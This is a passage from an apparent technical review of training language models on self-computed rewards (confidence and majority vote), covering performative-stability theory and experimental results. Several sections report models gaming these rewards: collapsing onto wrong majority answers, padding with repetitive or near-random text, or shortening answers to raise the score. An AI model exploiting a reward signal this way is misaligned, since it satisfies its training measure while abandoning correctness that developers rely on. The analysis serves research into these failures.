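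If k is above 1 and the initial policy gives every answer some probability, the policy converges to π_ref^(k/(k−1)), normalized to sum to one. Each round divides the distance to this limit, measured in log-odds, by k. The factor 1/k therefore corresponds to εβ/γ in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, and the threshold is k = 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse the same reward with a frozen measure, where the base model supplies both the scores and the reference. Their solution is the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/k, which is what the live version reaches after one round. Further rounds with a live measure add 1/k², 1/k³ and so on to the exponent. The sum is k/(k − 1) if k is above 1, and otherwise it grows without limit. For the reference of (0.6, 0.4), the first answer ends up with these probabilities:

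| KL coefficient k | Frozen measure | Live measure, in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1 |

Using a live measure makes little difference at k = 2 but a large difference at k = 1.25. At k = 1 or below, a live measure causes a policy that starts from the reference to collapse until it always gives the reference's most probable answer. The collapse is gradual at k = 1, where that answer's probability reaches 0.99 after ten rounds. At k = 0.5, it passes 0.99 in three rounds.

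Below the threshold, the loop has two possible end points, and which one it reaches also depends on the initial policy. At k = 0.5, a policy that starts with probability 0.3 on the first answer moves to 0.22, then 0.10, and collapses onto the second answer, even though the reference gives the first a higher probability.

The reference also has to stay fixed. If the developer replaced it with the latest policy after each round, the update would be π_new ∝ π_old^(1+1/k). The exponents would multiply from round to round, so a policy with a single most probable answer would collapse onto that answer at any k, and a larger penalty would only delay this.

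For k above 1, the stable policy in this example is also the optimal one. A policy's penalized score under its own scoring is (1 − k) Σ π log π + k Σ π log π_ref, and the stable policy, a power of the reference, maximizes it. The scores change with the policy, but this adds nothing to the gradient because the gradient of log π averages to zero under π.

With no KL penalty, the score is the average of log π. It cannot exceed zero, and it equals zero exactly when the policy always gives the same answer. Every such policy is therefore optimal, whether its answer is right or wrong. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two answers gives both the same reward, so changing its answers while the reward stays fixed would not raise the score. That policy is stable, though only barely, and its score of −0.693 is the lowest possible. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative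 Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier constructions in which stable models likewise have the highest performative risk.

As with cross-scoring, these results don't depend on which answer is correct, so a live measure at k = 1.25 strengthens the reference's top answer just as much when that answer is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, far below the threshold of 1. The comparison is rough because they rewarded self-certainty, GRPO rescales the rewards, and training stopped long before any limit. But if the reward were log π and optimization ran to completion, a coefficient that small would barely restrain the model. Even with a frozen measure, full optimization would raise the reference distribution to the power 201.

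### Where the analogy fails

In the loan example, the model in use determines the data, and the bank compares candidate models on those data with a fixed loss function. With self-reward, the current model determines the scoring rule, and the candidate model writes the answers that the rule scores. The original convergence theorem limits how much the data can shift but does not cover a scoring rule that changes, so it does not apply directly. Performative reinforcement learning fits better because it lets rewards depend on the policy.

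A more serious difference is that the bank's data include whether each borrower repaid. The bank has a fair reason to want a stable lending model, because such a model fits real repayments, even though the bank's decisions influenced them. A self-computed reward may involve no such outcome. Stability then means only that the model's answers already suit its own scoring, so a model that always repeats the same mistake can be perfectly stable.

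The optimum is easier to pursue with self-reward than in lending, but there is less reason to want it. A bank does not know how applicants would respond to a model it has never used, which is the main reason optimal models are hard to find. With self-reward, a developer can calculate R(a, m) for any two models at hand and can often differentiate it. Without a penalty, however, the optimum may be any policy that is completely certain of its answers.

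Neural networks also break the convexity assumption. The log-probability example avoids this problem by treating the probability of every answer as a separate number that training can set freely. In a real network, one change to the parameters alters the answers to many prompts at once, and the loss can have many low points. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) reports that even linear function approximation, which is far simpler than a neural network, makes the regularized objective of Mandal and colleagues lose its strong concavity (the equivalent of strong convexity for maximization). Convergence then needs a new argument. A network's training may still converge, but a developer cannot infer this from a KL coefficient above some threshold.

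### Stability under weaker assumptions

Recent work has removed many of these assumptions, but it guarantees only a weaker kind of stability. Farina and Perdomo let the learner keep all the models from a training run and pick one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single alternative model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that the models produced by any no-regret algorithm form an approximately stable mixture, for any distribution map. The proof works because regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who chooses each round's loss after seeing the learner's model, and an environment that responds to the model is no worse than such an opponent.

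In the alternating-forecast example, a learner that retrains on the whole history of outcomes, instead of only the latest, makes forecasts that settle near ½. The mixture of those forecasts is almost stable, although no single stable forecast exists. Farina and Perdomo also cite a proof by other researchers that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, so nobody expects an efficient general method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of models the learner must deploy to find a stable mixture.

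Farina and Perdomo see their result as explaining why common algorithms such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops. They define a runaway loop as one in which a learner keeps updating because its model never fits the latest data. This definition excludes a policy that has collapsed onto one wrong answer, because such a policy no longer has any reason to update. The algorithms they analyse also need convex or nearly convex losses, and the training loss of a language model is neither.

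*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) extends the approach to policies and finds that mixtures can achieve local stability but not always global stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better, on average, in the environments that the mixture brings about. Local stability compares policies only in the states that the deployed policies already visit, and Mandal achieves it without any assumptions about the environment. In Mandal's counterexample for global stability, a policy must survive a chain of steps, each with one safe and one risky action, and which action is safe depends on the deployed policy in a way that makes that policy fare worse. One mixture is exactly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount.

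The obstacle in that example is the changing transitions. If they stay within a narrow range, Mandal proves approximate global stability without any limit on how the rewards respond to the policy. A model that grades its own answers is close to this case, because only the rewards change. For a single prompt with two possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, Mandal's bound implies that after 100 rounds no fixed policy would beat the mixture by more than about 0.06. Majority vote and rescaled written grades lie between 0 and 1, but log π does not, because it has no lower limit. The bound also assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. It holds for any reward between 0 and 1, including one that favours wrong answers.

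Two other papers from 2026 apply the theory directly to language models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the retraining of language models with performative stability and with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lose part of the range of the original data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a self-evolving system in which a router determines which responses the system samples, and so shapes the data for the router's next update. They prove how sampling errors pass from one round to the next and construct confidence regions for the stable point. In their experiments, conventional confidence regions missed the stable point much more often than their stated level implied. The new regions are an improvement for estimating where such a system is heading, but the proofs assume smoothness, strong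 convexity and limited sensitivity. The regions also describe only uncertainty about the stable point and don't guarantee that the router makes good choices there.

A measure outside the model can also become part of the loop. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that learns from the outputs its users choose, while the users' preferences drift towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on these chosen outputs, then for every possible item there is an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users like it best. An item that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' preferences takes over completely. This resembles the log-probability example at k = 0.5, where the starting policy determined the winner.

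Wei and colleagues also prove that mixing in enough fixed reference data leaves a single equilibrium, which the system approaches from any start. Their experiments with image generators and with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, support the analysis. But the theory can require a very large amount of reference data. For fixed preferences and a moderate setting of how sharply users choose, their general sensitivity bound guarantees convergence when users' selections make up less than about 0.7 per cent of the training mix. The system may well converge at much higher shares, but this bound does not prove it. The reference data also help to determine where the equilibrium lies, so with poor reference data the system can converge reliably to a poor result.

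## Why confidence rewards strengthen what the model already prefers

In the two-answer examples, the log-probability reward usually pushed the policy towards the answer it already gave most often, whether or not it was right. Other self-computed rewards behave similarly, but some favour the most common answer and others favour the answer whose text is easiest to predict.

### What each formula rewards

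Let p_t be the model's distribution over the next token at position t of an answer, and let y_t be the token the model wrote there. The answer has T tokens, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What it favours besides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Predictable text |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | Repetition |
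| Sequence log-probability | Σ log p_t(y_t) | Short answers |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) | Repetition |
| Sequence probability | Π p_t(y_t) | Short answers |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 | Common answers |

An answer of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.12, and one of 200 tokens at 0.98 each has a probability of 0.018. Sequence probability and its logarithm are therefore higher for the short answer, although the model was more confident at every step of the long one. Dividing the logarithm by length reverses the order (−0.105 against −0.020) but can reward repetition. If the model pads the long answer with 200 repetitive tokens at 0.999 each, the average improves from −0.020 to −0.011. Token entropy has the same weakness, because it is usually low when a model copies its own last line. In training,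 He and colleagues found that the probability reward made answers too brief and the two averaged rewards made them repetitive.

Self-certainty is also an average, so a long run of near-certain tokens can keep it high despite a few doubtful ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model trained on self-certainty. The model had to add up the divisors of 284, excluding 284 itself, then do the same with the total. An early checkpoint answered correctly, with a self-certainty of 93.7. The final checkpoint repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors and worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but still left 142 off the list. Its wrong answer had a self-certainty of 101.6. The scoring model may also have changed between the two checkpoints, so the change in the answer may not account for the whole increase.

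Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

He et al. show that most of these rewards are versions of one quantity, the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and an anchor distribution. For self-certainty, the anchor is the uniform distribution. For token entropy, it is the model's own distribution, and for the log-probability rewards, it puts all its weight on the token the model wrote. None of these anchors contains information about whether the answer is right.

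### How majority vote concentrates the policy

He and colleagues work out the majority-vote case in detail, with a KL penalty of coefficient k whose reference is the policy at the start of each round. By the standard solution, a round of training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/k) and rescales the results. Since r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, only the majority answer gets a boost. If p is its total probability, over all the solutions that lead to it, then

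p_new = p e^(1/k) / (p e^(1/k) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/k). Suppose a problem has three possible answers, the most common one is wrong, and k is 1:

| Round | Favourite (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
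| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The average reward equals the probability of the model's favourite answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.97 while accuracy falls from 35 to 2 per cent. Training reinforced the wrong answer because it started five percentage points more likely than the correct one.

This result depends on updating the reference during training. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, shows that if the reference stays at the starting policy, repeated exact optimization with a fixed coefficient k can stop changing the policy after one update. In our example, the favourite reaches 0.64 and stays there, because the reward for it is still 1 and the penalty still pulls it towards 0.40, but the right answer has already dropped to 0.21. A very small k removes most of this protection, since at k = 0.005 a single full update multiplies the favourite's odds by e^200.

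### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

In their theorem, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer is the same in every round and that every update raises its probability, p. They conclude that p converges geometrically to 1 at the rate e^(−1/k). In the limit, the model writes only solutions that end in the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before, so training has selected among the model's existing solutions without improving any of them.

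The rate is correct for full updates. In the example, the gap 1 − p is multiplied by 0.59 in the first round, then by 0.47, 0.41 and 0.38, approaching e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. In practice, a training step covers only a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, so the gap near the end is multiplied by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/k)) per round. With η = 0.1 and k = 1 this factor is 0.94, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 35 rounds instead of two or three. The stated rate does not apply to such partial updates, since He and colleagues prove it only for η = 1.

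The assumption that every update raises p is also too weak to guarantee convergence to 1. A favourite whose probability went 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on would rise every round without passing 0.60. The proof uses a stronger condition, that η never falls below some positive minimum. Under that condition, p converges to 1 geometrically for partial updates too, but He and colleagues' bound on the speed holds only in the limit. In the example with η = 0.1, the gap between p and 1 shrinks by 4.1 per cent in the first round and by 6.3 per cent per round near the end.

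To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, drawing 1,024 samples at each step. On the four problems they report, the majority answer initially made up between 7 and 15 per cent of the samples. The majority answer never changed, and after 50 steps it made up at least 98.5 per cent.

With fewer samples, the majority answer can easily change. If the model in the three-answer example writes seven answers, the wrong favourite wins outright 39 per cent of the time and the right answer 29 per cent. If the right answer won one vote and a full update followed, its probability would rise to 0.59 and it would become the new favourite. Even with 1,024 samples, the right answer would win about 3 per cent of the time. *SIMIT* bounds the probability that the original favourite remains the favourite over many rounds, and this bound becomes useful once that favourite is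 well ahead. With small samples, the final answer therefore depends partly on luck, but whichever answer gets ahead still tends to become dominant.

The majority-vote reward ignores the size of the majority, which helps indicate whether the answer is right. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that in a trained 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell. Yet the reward is 1 for the winning answer whether it has 40 or 95 per cent of the votes. In a sense, GRPO's rescaling makes this worse, because it gives each winning answer an advantage of 1.22 in the first case and only 0.23 in the second.

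Sharpening of this kind can't explain every collapse. If training only taught the model to give its own majority answer to each problem, accuracy would end up equal to the share of problems whose majority answer was right. In an extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates with rewards fixed by the first batch of votes. The reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The model had presumably lost the ability to produce right answers it once favoured, a change the theorem does not cover.

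### Why wrong votes can cancel across problems

The theorem assumes that the model trains on a single problem. In practice, each update combines gradients from many problems, which all change the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined majority-vote update still raised the expected accuracy on 82 per cent of them, at least for a small step.

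Their explanation is that the errors point in unrelated directions. A hundred arrows of length 1 add up to a length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, and 100 if they all point the same way. When Wilson and colleagues trained on correct answers, the gradients of different problems pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. The errors from wrong votes had average cosines of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards. In a large enough batch, the useful part of the update therefore becomes larger than the errors, no matter how many of the votes are wrong.

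By the same reasoning, majority vote should fail when its errors follow a pattern. If a random 30 per cent of correctness labels are wrong, the expected update shrinks to 40 per cent of its original length but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips at this rate left the direction intact. When they instead flipped the same share of labels by choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, the direction was lost. A misconception that affects many problems in the same way would do similar damage, and so might repeated training on a few problems.

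This is good evidence that majority vote can improve a model in ways the per-problem theorem rules out. But it covers single updates at the checkpoints Wilson and colleagues examined. Over a whole run, training on correct answers still produced a more accurate model than training on the majority vote.

### Early gains from a reward that does not track truth

Lu and colleagues constructed a small example in which rewarding self-certainty first improves a model and then ruins it. An answer has two tokens, each B, C or W, and is correct exactly when the first token is C. The model initially chooses B as the first token with probability 0.80, C with 0.19 and W with 0.01. The distribution of the second token depends on the first and stays fixed during training. It is uniform after B, more concentrated after C and most concentrated after W. Lu and colleagues chose these distributions so that the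 second token adds 0 to the answer's self-certainty after B, 1 after C and 2 after W.

The first token's distribution adds the same amount to every answer, so GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the group's mean. What remains is a preference for W over C and for C over B. The model has a single parameter θ, which starts at zero, and the probabilities of B, C and W are proportional to

0.80, 0.19 e^θ and 0.01 e^(2θ).

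Training raises θ without limit. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, then gives a wrong answer, a right answer and a wrong answer again:

| θ | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) | Greedy answer | Average self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | Right | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | Wrong | 1.48 |
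| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 | Wrong | 2.67 |

The greedy answer becomes right at θ ≈ 1.44 and wrong again at θ ≈ 2.94. The chance of sampling a right answer peaks at 0.515, when θ is about 2.19, and then falls towards zero. Average self-certainty dips at the start, because the first token's distribution becomes more even as C's probability approaches B's. It then rises without limit, even as accuracy falls.

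The reward ranks the answers in the same order throughout training. At the start, W is so rare that 93 per cent of groups of seven answers do not contain it. Training therefore mostly compares B with C, and self-certainty happens to score the right answer higher. Once B has become rare, the comparison that matters is between C and W, and self-certainty scores the wrong answer higher. Early improvement shows that the reward ranks the model's current answers in a useful order, but not how it will rank the answers the model writes later.

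Training on self-certainty drives accuracy to zero, but checking the reward before training would not have revealed the problem. About 99 per cent of the starting model's wrong answers begin with B and therefore score lower than any right answer, so self-certainty would have looked like an excellent guide to correctness.

The example also shows that confidence rewards don't always amplify the model's initial preference. The model initially gives the winning answer only 1 per cent of the time, but that answer wins because its text is the most predictable.

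Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient from any group of answers lies between 0 and ½, so unstable step sizes don't cause the fall. But their construction has one prompt, one parameter, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty. A KL penalty towards the starting policy would help. Without GRPO's rescaling, a penalty with coefficient k would stop training at θ = 1/k. A coefficient of about 0.46 would therefore stop it at the peak, but a developer would need to know which answer is right to choose that value. The coefficient of 0.005 that Lu and colleagues used in their own experiments would allow θ to reach 200. Their theorem proves that the rise and fall can happen under self-certainty, but it doesn't prove that this must happen in a real model.

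### What sharpening guarantees

In a more favourable account, Huang and colleagues argue that training on a model's own scores cannot create information but may make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. Greedy decoding can miss that answer. Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, it splits evenly between two continuations, and after B, it has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an answer of probability 0.30, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.40.

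Huang and colleagues count training as successful if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, the new model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the base model's most probable answer. Greedy decoding is certain to find that answer once its probability exceeds one half. They analyse two methods, both of which score answers by the base model's log-probability and keep that score fixed during training.

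One method draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. It succeeds if the trained model can represent the distribution of these selected answers, and if the base model gives its top answer enough probability to appear among the samples. The number of samples needed grows with the coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π_base(y*), where y* is the top answer to a prompt. If that answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, 1/π_base(y*) is about 28,500. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method that only samples and scores answers has this dependence in the worst case.

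The other method, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, needs further assumptions. One is that the top answer is more probable than every other answer by some minimum ratio, called the margin. If two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal, so training has to be extremely precise to separate them. A version that explores unlikely answers can replace the coverage requirement with a condition on the structure of the model class.

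All these guarantees concern the base model's most probable answer. In the three-answer example, that answer is wrong, and a successfully sharpened model would give it nearly every time. Huang and colleagues separately assume that the most probable answer is useful, and they offer evidence for this. On competition mathematics, correct answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples was often more accurate than greedy decoding.

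Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern within the reasoning. After each step of a solution, they measured how probable its final answer was under the model, relative to the answers from the model's other attempts. In correct solutions, these probabilities tended to favour the final answer early and consistently, while in incorrect ones they fluctuated for longer. These results make it plausible that sharpening often helps. However, they come from answers generated before the model was trained on the reward, and the three-branch construction shows that such a correlation between confidence and correctness can be strong at the start and reverse later.

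### What repeated self-rewarding guarantees

Huang and colleagues keep their measure fixed. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead analyse repeated rounds in which the latest model supplies both the log-probability reward and the reference for the KL penalty. They define a condition number κ_t, the average of 1/π_t(y_t*), where y_t* is the current model's most probable answer. It is large when the model spreads its probability widely. They prove that after a single round, in the worst case, the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most 1/2 on a share of prompts that is at least of order √(κ₀ log|Π| / n). Here n is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from.

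Over T rounds, their main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1 / (γ δ √n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Both must stay above zero throughout training. The theorem also assumes that the trained model can represent the ideal update and that the KL coefficient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

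Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model, because the part containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially. They describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support that description, because the answer it refers to is whichever one the final model prefers. That answer need not be correct, or even be the one the base model preferred. In the three-answer example, exact updates at k = 1 raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.99 in five rounds, which is a success by the theorem's standard.

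Even the claim about poor initial models is weaker than it seems. Because c covers every round, including the start, the initial model gives its top answer a probability of at least c on every prompt, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The part of the limit that fades is therefore never larger than the part that remains, and extra rounds can at best halve the limit. If the initial model gives its top answer a probability of only one in a million on some prompt, 1/√c is at least 1,000 however long training continues, and only more examples per round can compensate.

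## What happened when confidence or majority vote was the only reward

The mathematics of sharpening shows where training on a self-computed reward can end, but not how soon a real model reaches that point or how much it improves before then. In most experiments, accuracy rose quickly at first, sometimes as fast as when correct answers were used for the reward, and then fell if training continued long enough.

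### The early gains

Intuitor is Zhao and colleagues' name for GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on majority vote. They tested all the versions on MATH500 (the 500 competition problems from the opening example), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval-O (predicting what a short program returns). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

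| Reward in training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the majority answer worked about as well in mathematics as rewarding the correct answer. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well in mathematics but much better on code, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reward computed over the whole text, not just the final answer, encourages the model to explain itself. Their model did often reason in words before it wrote a program.

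The LiveCodeBench gain depends heavily on the KL coefficient, though. The model scored 15.3 per cent with a coefficient of 0.005 and 13.0 per cent with 0.01, but 8.1 per cent with no KL penalty, which is worse than before training. The CRUXEval-O result is more robust, since all four coefficients tested beat training on correct answers.

The mathematics gain also came within the first ten of the 58 training steps. At that point the model scored 61.8 per cent on MATH500 and 81.1 per cent on GSM8K, both slightly higher than at the end. Only the code results kept improving after step ten.

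Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority vote over 32 answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model. They tried three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past rounds of the AIME (a difficult American school competition), and 17,398 mostly harder problems from the DAPO collection. With every set, peak accuracy on competitions left out of training was about double the starting level. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers. With DAPO, it was about 75 per cent of the final accuracy reached that way.

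Zhao and colleagues also report gains on larger models. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 63.6 to 75.0 per cent, the same as rewarding correct answers did, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 67.4 to 77.0, slightly more than rewarding correct answers. Self-certainty may also be useful as a warm-up. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 67.2 per cent after one pass through the problems with self-certainty as the reward and a second with correct answers, compared with 64.4 after two passes with correct answers. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, so the result needs repeating.

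### How much of the gain is formatting

A model can fail a benchmark problem it has solved, for example by never putting the result in the box where the grading program looks for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, checked for this by sorting the answers of Qwen2.5-3B to MATH500 by format as well as correctness, before and during training on its own confidence:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
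|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps, a grader that counts only properly formatted answers would show a gain of 28 problems, although the model was solving no more problems than before. By step 40 it was solving fewer. The paper gives the number solved at step 40 as 235, which would be a loss of 56, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones. The two totals were apparently swapped, so the loss is 30 problems.

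Zhao and colleagues' main result, on the same model and test, was a gain from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, or 34 problems. If their untrained model also lost about 31 right answers to bad formatting, nearly all of that gain could have come from better formatting. The comparison is rough because the prompts and graders differed. Formatting could also explain much of the gain from training with correct answers.

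Other results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K and often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After one pass of Intuitor, it scored 71.1 per cent. Qwen3-14B started at 79.4 per cent on competition problems but only 48.0 per cent on grade-school ones, and training raised the grade-school score to 86.4 per cent. A model that did so well on competition problems could surely already do grade-school arithmetic but was failing to present it. Even some of the gain on code seems to be of this kind. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the 3-billion-parameter model returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" unchanged for the first 20 steps of training, and a correct program appeared at step 40.

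If format explains much of the gain, a model that already follows instructions should gain less. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with its instruction-tuned counterpart, which has also been trained to respond to requests. They averaged the two models' parameters in various proportions and trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15 per cent of the instruction-tuned model improved clearly, but the 20 per cent blend and the pure instruction-tuned model hardly improved. The blends that improved also started with higher entropy (0.49 and above, against 0.44 and below), and Zhang and colleagues treat initial entropy as the deciding factor. Their experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of instruction-following, because blending changes both.

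The rule is not absolute, either. Zhao and colleagues raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent. When Lu and colleagues trained the same model with Intuitor, its average score over 12 benchmarks rose only from 24.7 to 24.9, even at the best checkpoint.

One result is hard to explain by formatting. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority vote on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers, and tested it on the same problems. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples gave the right answer 50.8 per cent of the time. After training, a single sample was right 68.1 per cent of the time. A few badly formatted samples make little difference to a vote that large, so the model had apparently learned to solve problems on which its most common answer used to be wrong. The difference is only about five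 problems, and models from this family may have seen some of the 30 in pretraining. Still, a smaller model showed the same pattern, with 37.3 per cent for the vote before training and 48.9 per cent for a single sample after.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

The most thorough study of longer training is by He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, 64 at a time with eight answers to each. They compared majority vote with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole answer. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, averaging over 32 answers per problem.

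The probability reward failed because responses became too short, and token entropy and average log-probability failed because responses became repetitive, as the formulas for these rewards would suggest. Majority vote and self-certainty did best. With suitable settings, accuracy declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data, about 270 steps.

Before concluding that the decline was unavoidable, He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent it. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens), the number of answers per problem, the KL penalty and the number of separate updates made from each batch. Several of these had large effects. With majority vote, making 64 small updates from one batch, so that most of the rewards came from an outdated version of the model, caused collapse within 20 steps. Sampling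 32 answers per problem caused collapse within 180 steps and sampling 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. Larger votes are more reliable, so they should have delayed collapse if unreliable votes were the main problem. He and colleagues argue that larger votes also strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority vote by only about 40 steps. When He et al. combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

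The one exception in their results was self-certainty with a KL penalty, which did not collapse. Without the penalty, self-certainty was unusually insensitive to the number of answers per problem, though accuracy barely improved in those runs. This would make self-certainty the safe choice among confidence rewards.

The replication by Lu and colleagues makes that result much less reassuring. They ran Intuitor on three small models with the same KL coefficient of 0.005. On Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.43 per cent to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved early and then deteriorated. The models and training problems differed from those in He and colleagues' runs, so both results can be right, but a developer can't count on self-certainty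 being stable as a reward.

Shafayat and colleagues saw a more abrupt failure with majority vote. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped, and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The model was writing a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which gets the full reward under majority vote. The same thing happened with the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through them.

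### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 passes, using average log-probability as the reward. They tracked each copy's greedy answer.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right. The model only became more certain of the answer it already gave. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the most confident of the eight samples was usually right even when the greedy answer was wrong, so the reward pulled the model towards the right answer. On the problem that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong.

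Training on one problem also changed the answers to others. He et al. picked six problems on which the most confident sample was usually wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the two problems that had previously gone from wrong to right. Both became right again, even though training had reinforced wrong answers to a different problem. The result shows that sharpening spreads between problems, and it fits Wilson et al.'s finding that, in a large batch, a problem's own gradient has little to do with how its answer changes. It does not show that reinforcing mistakes usually helps, because confidence was already known to favour the right answer on both test problems.

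### Why small datasets are an exception

Training on a small number of problems can avoid collapse. He et al. drew random subsets of the DAPO dataset, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps with majority vote as the reward. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

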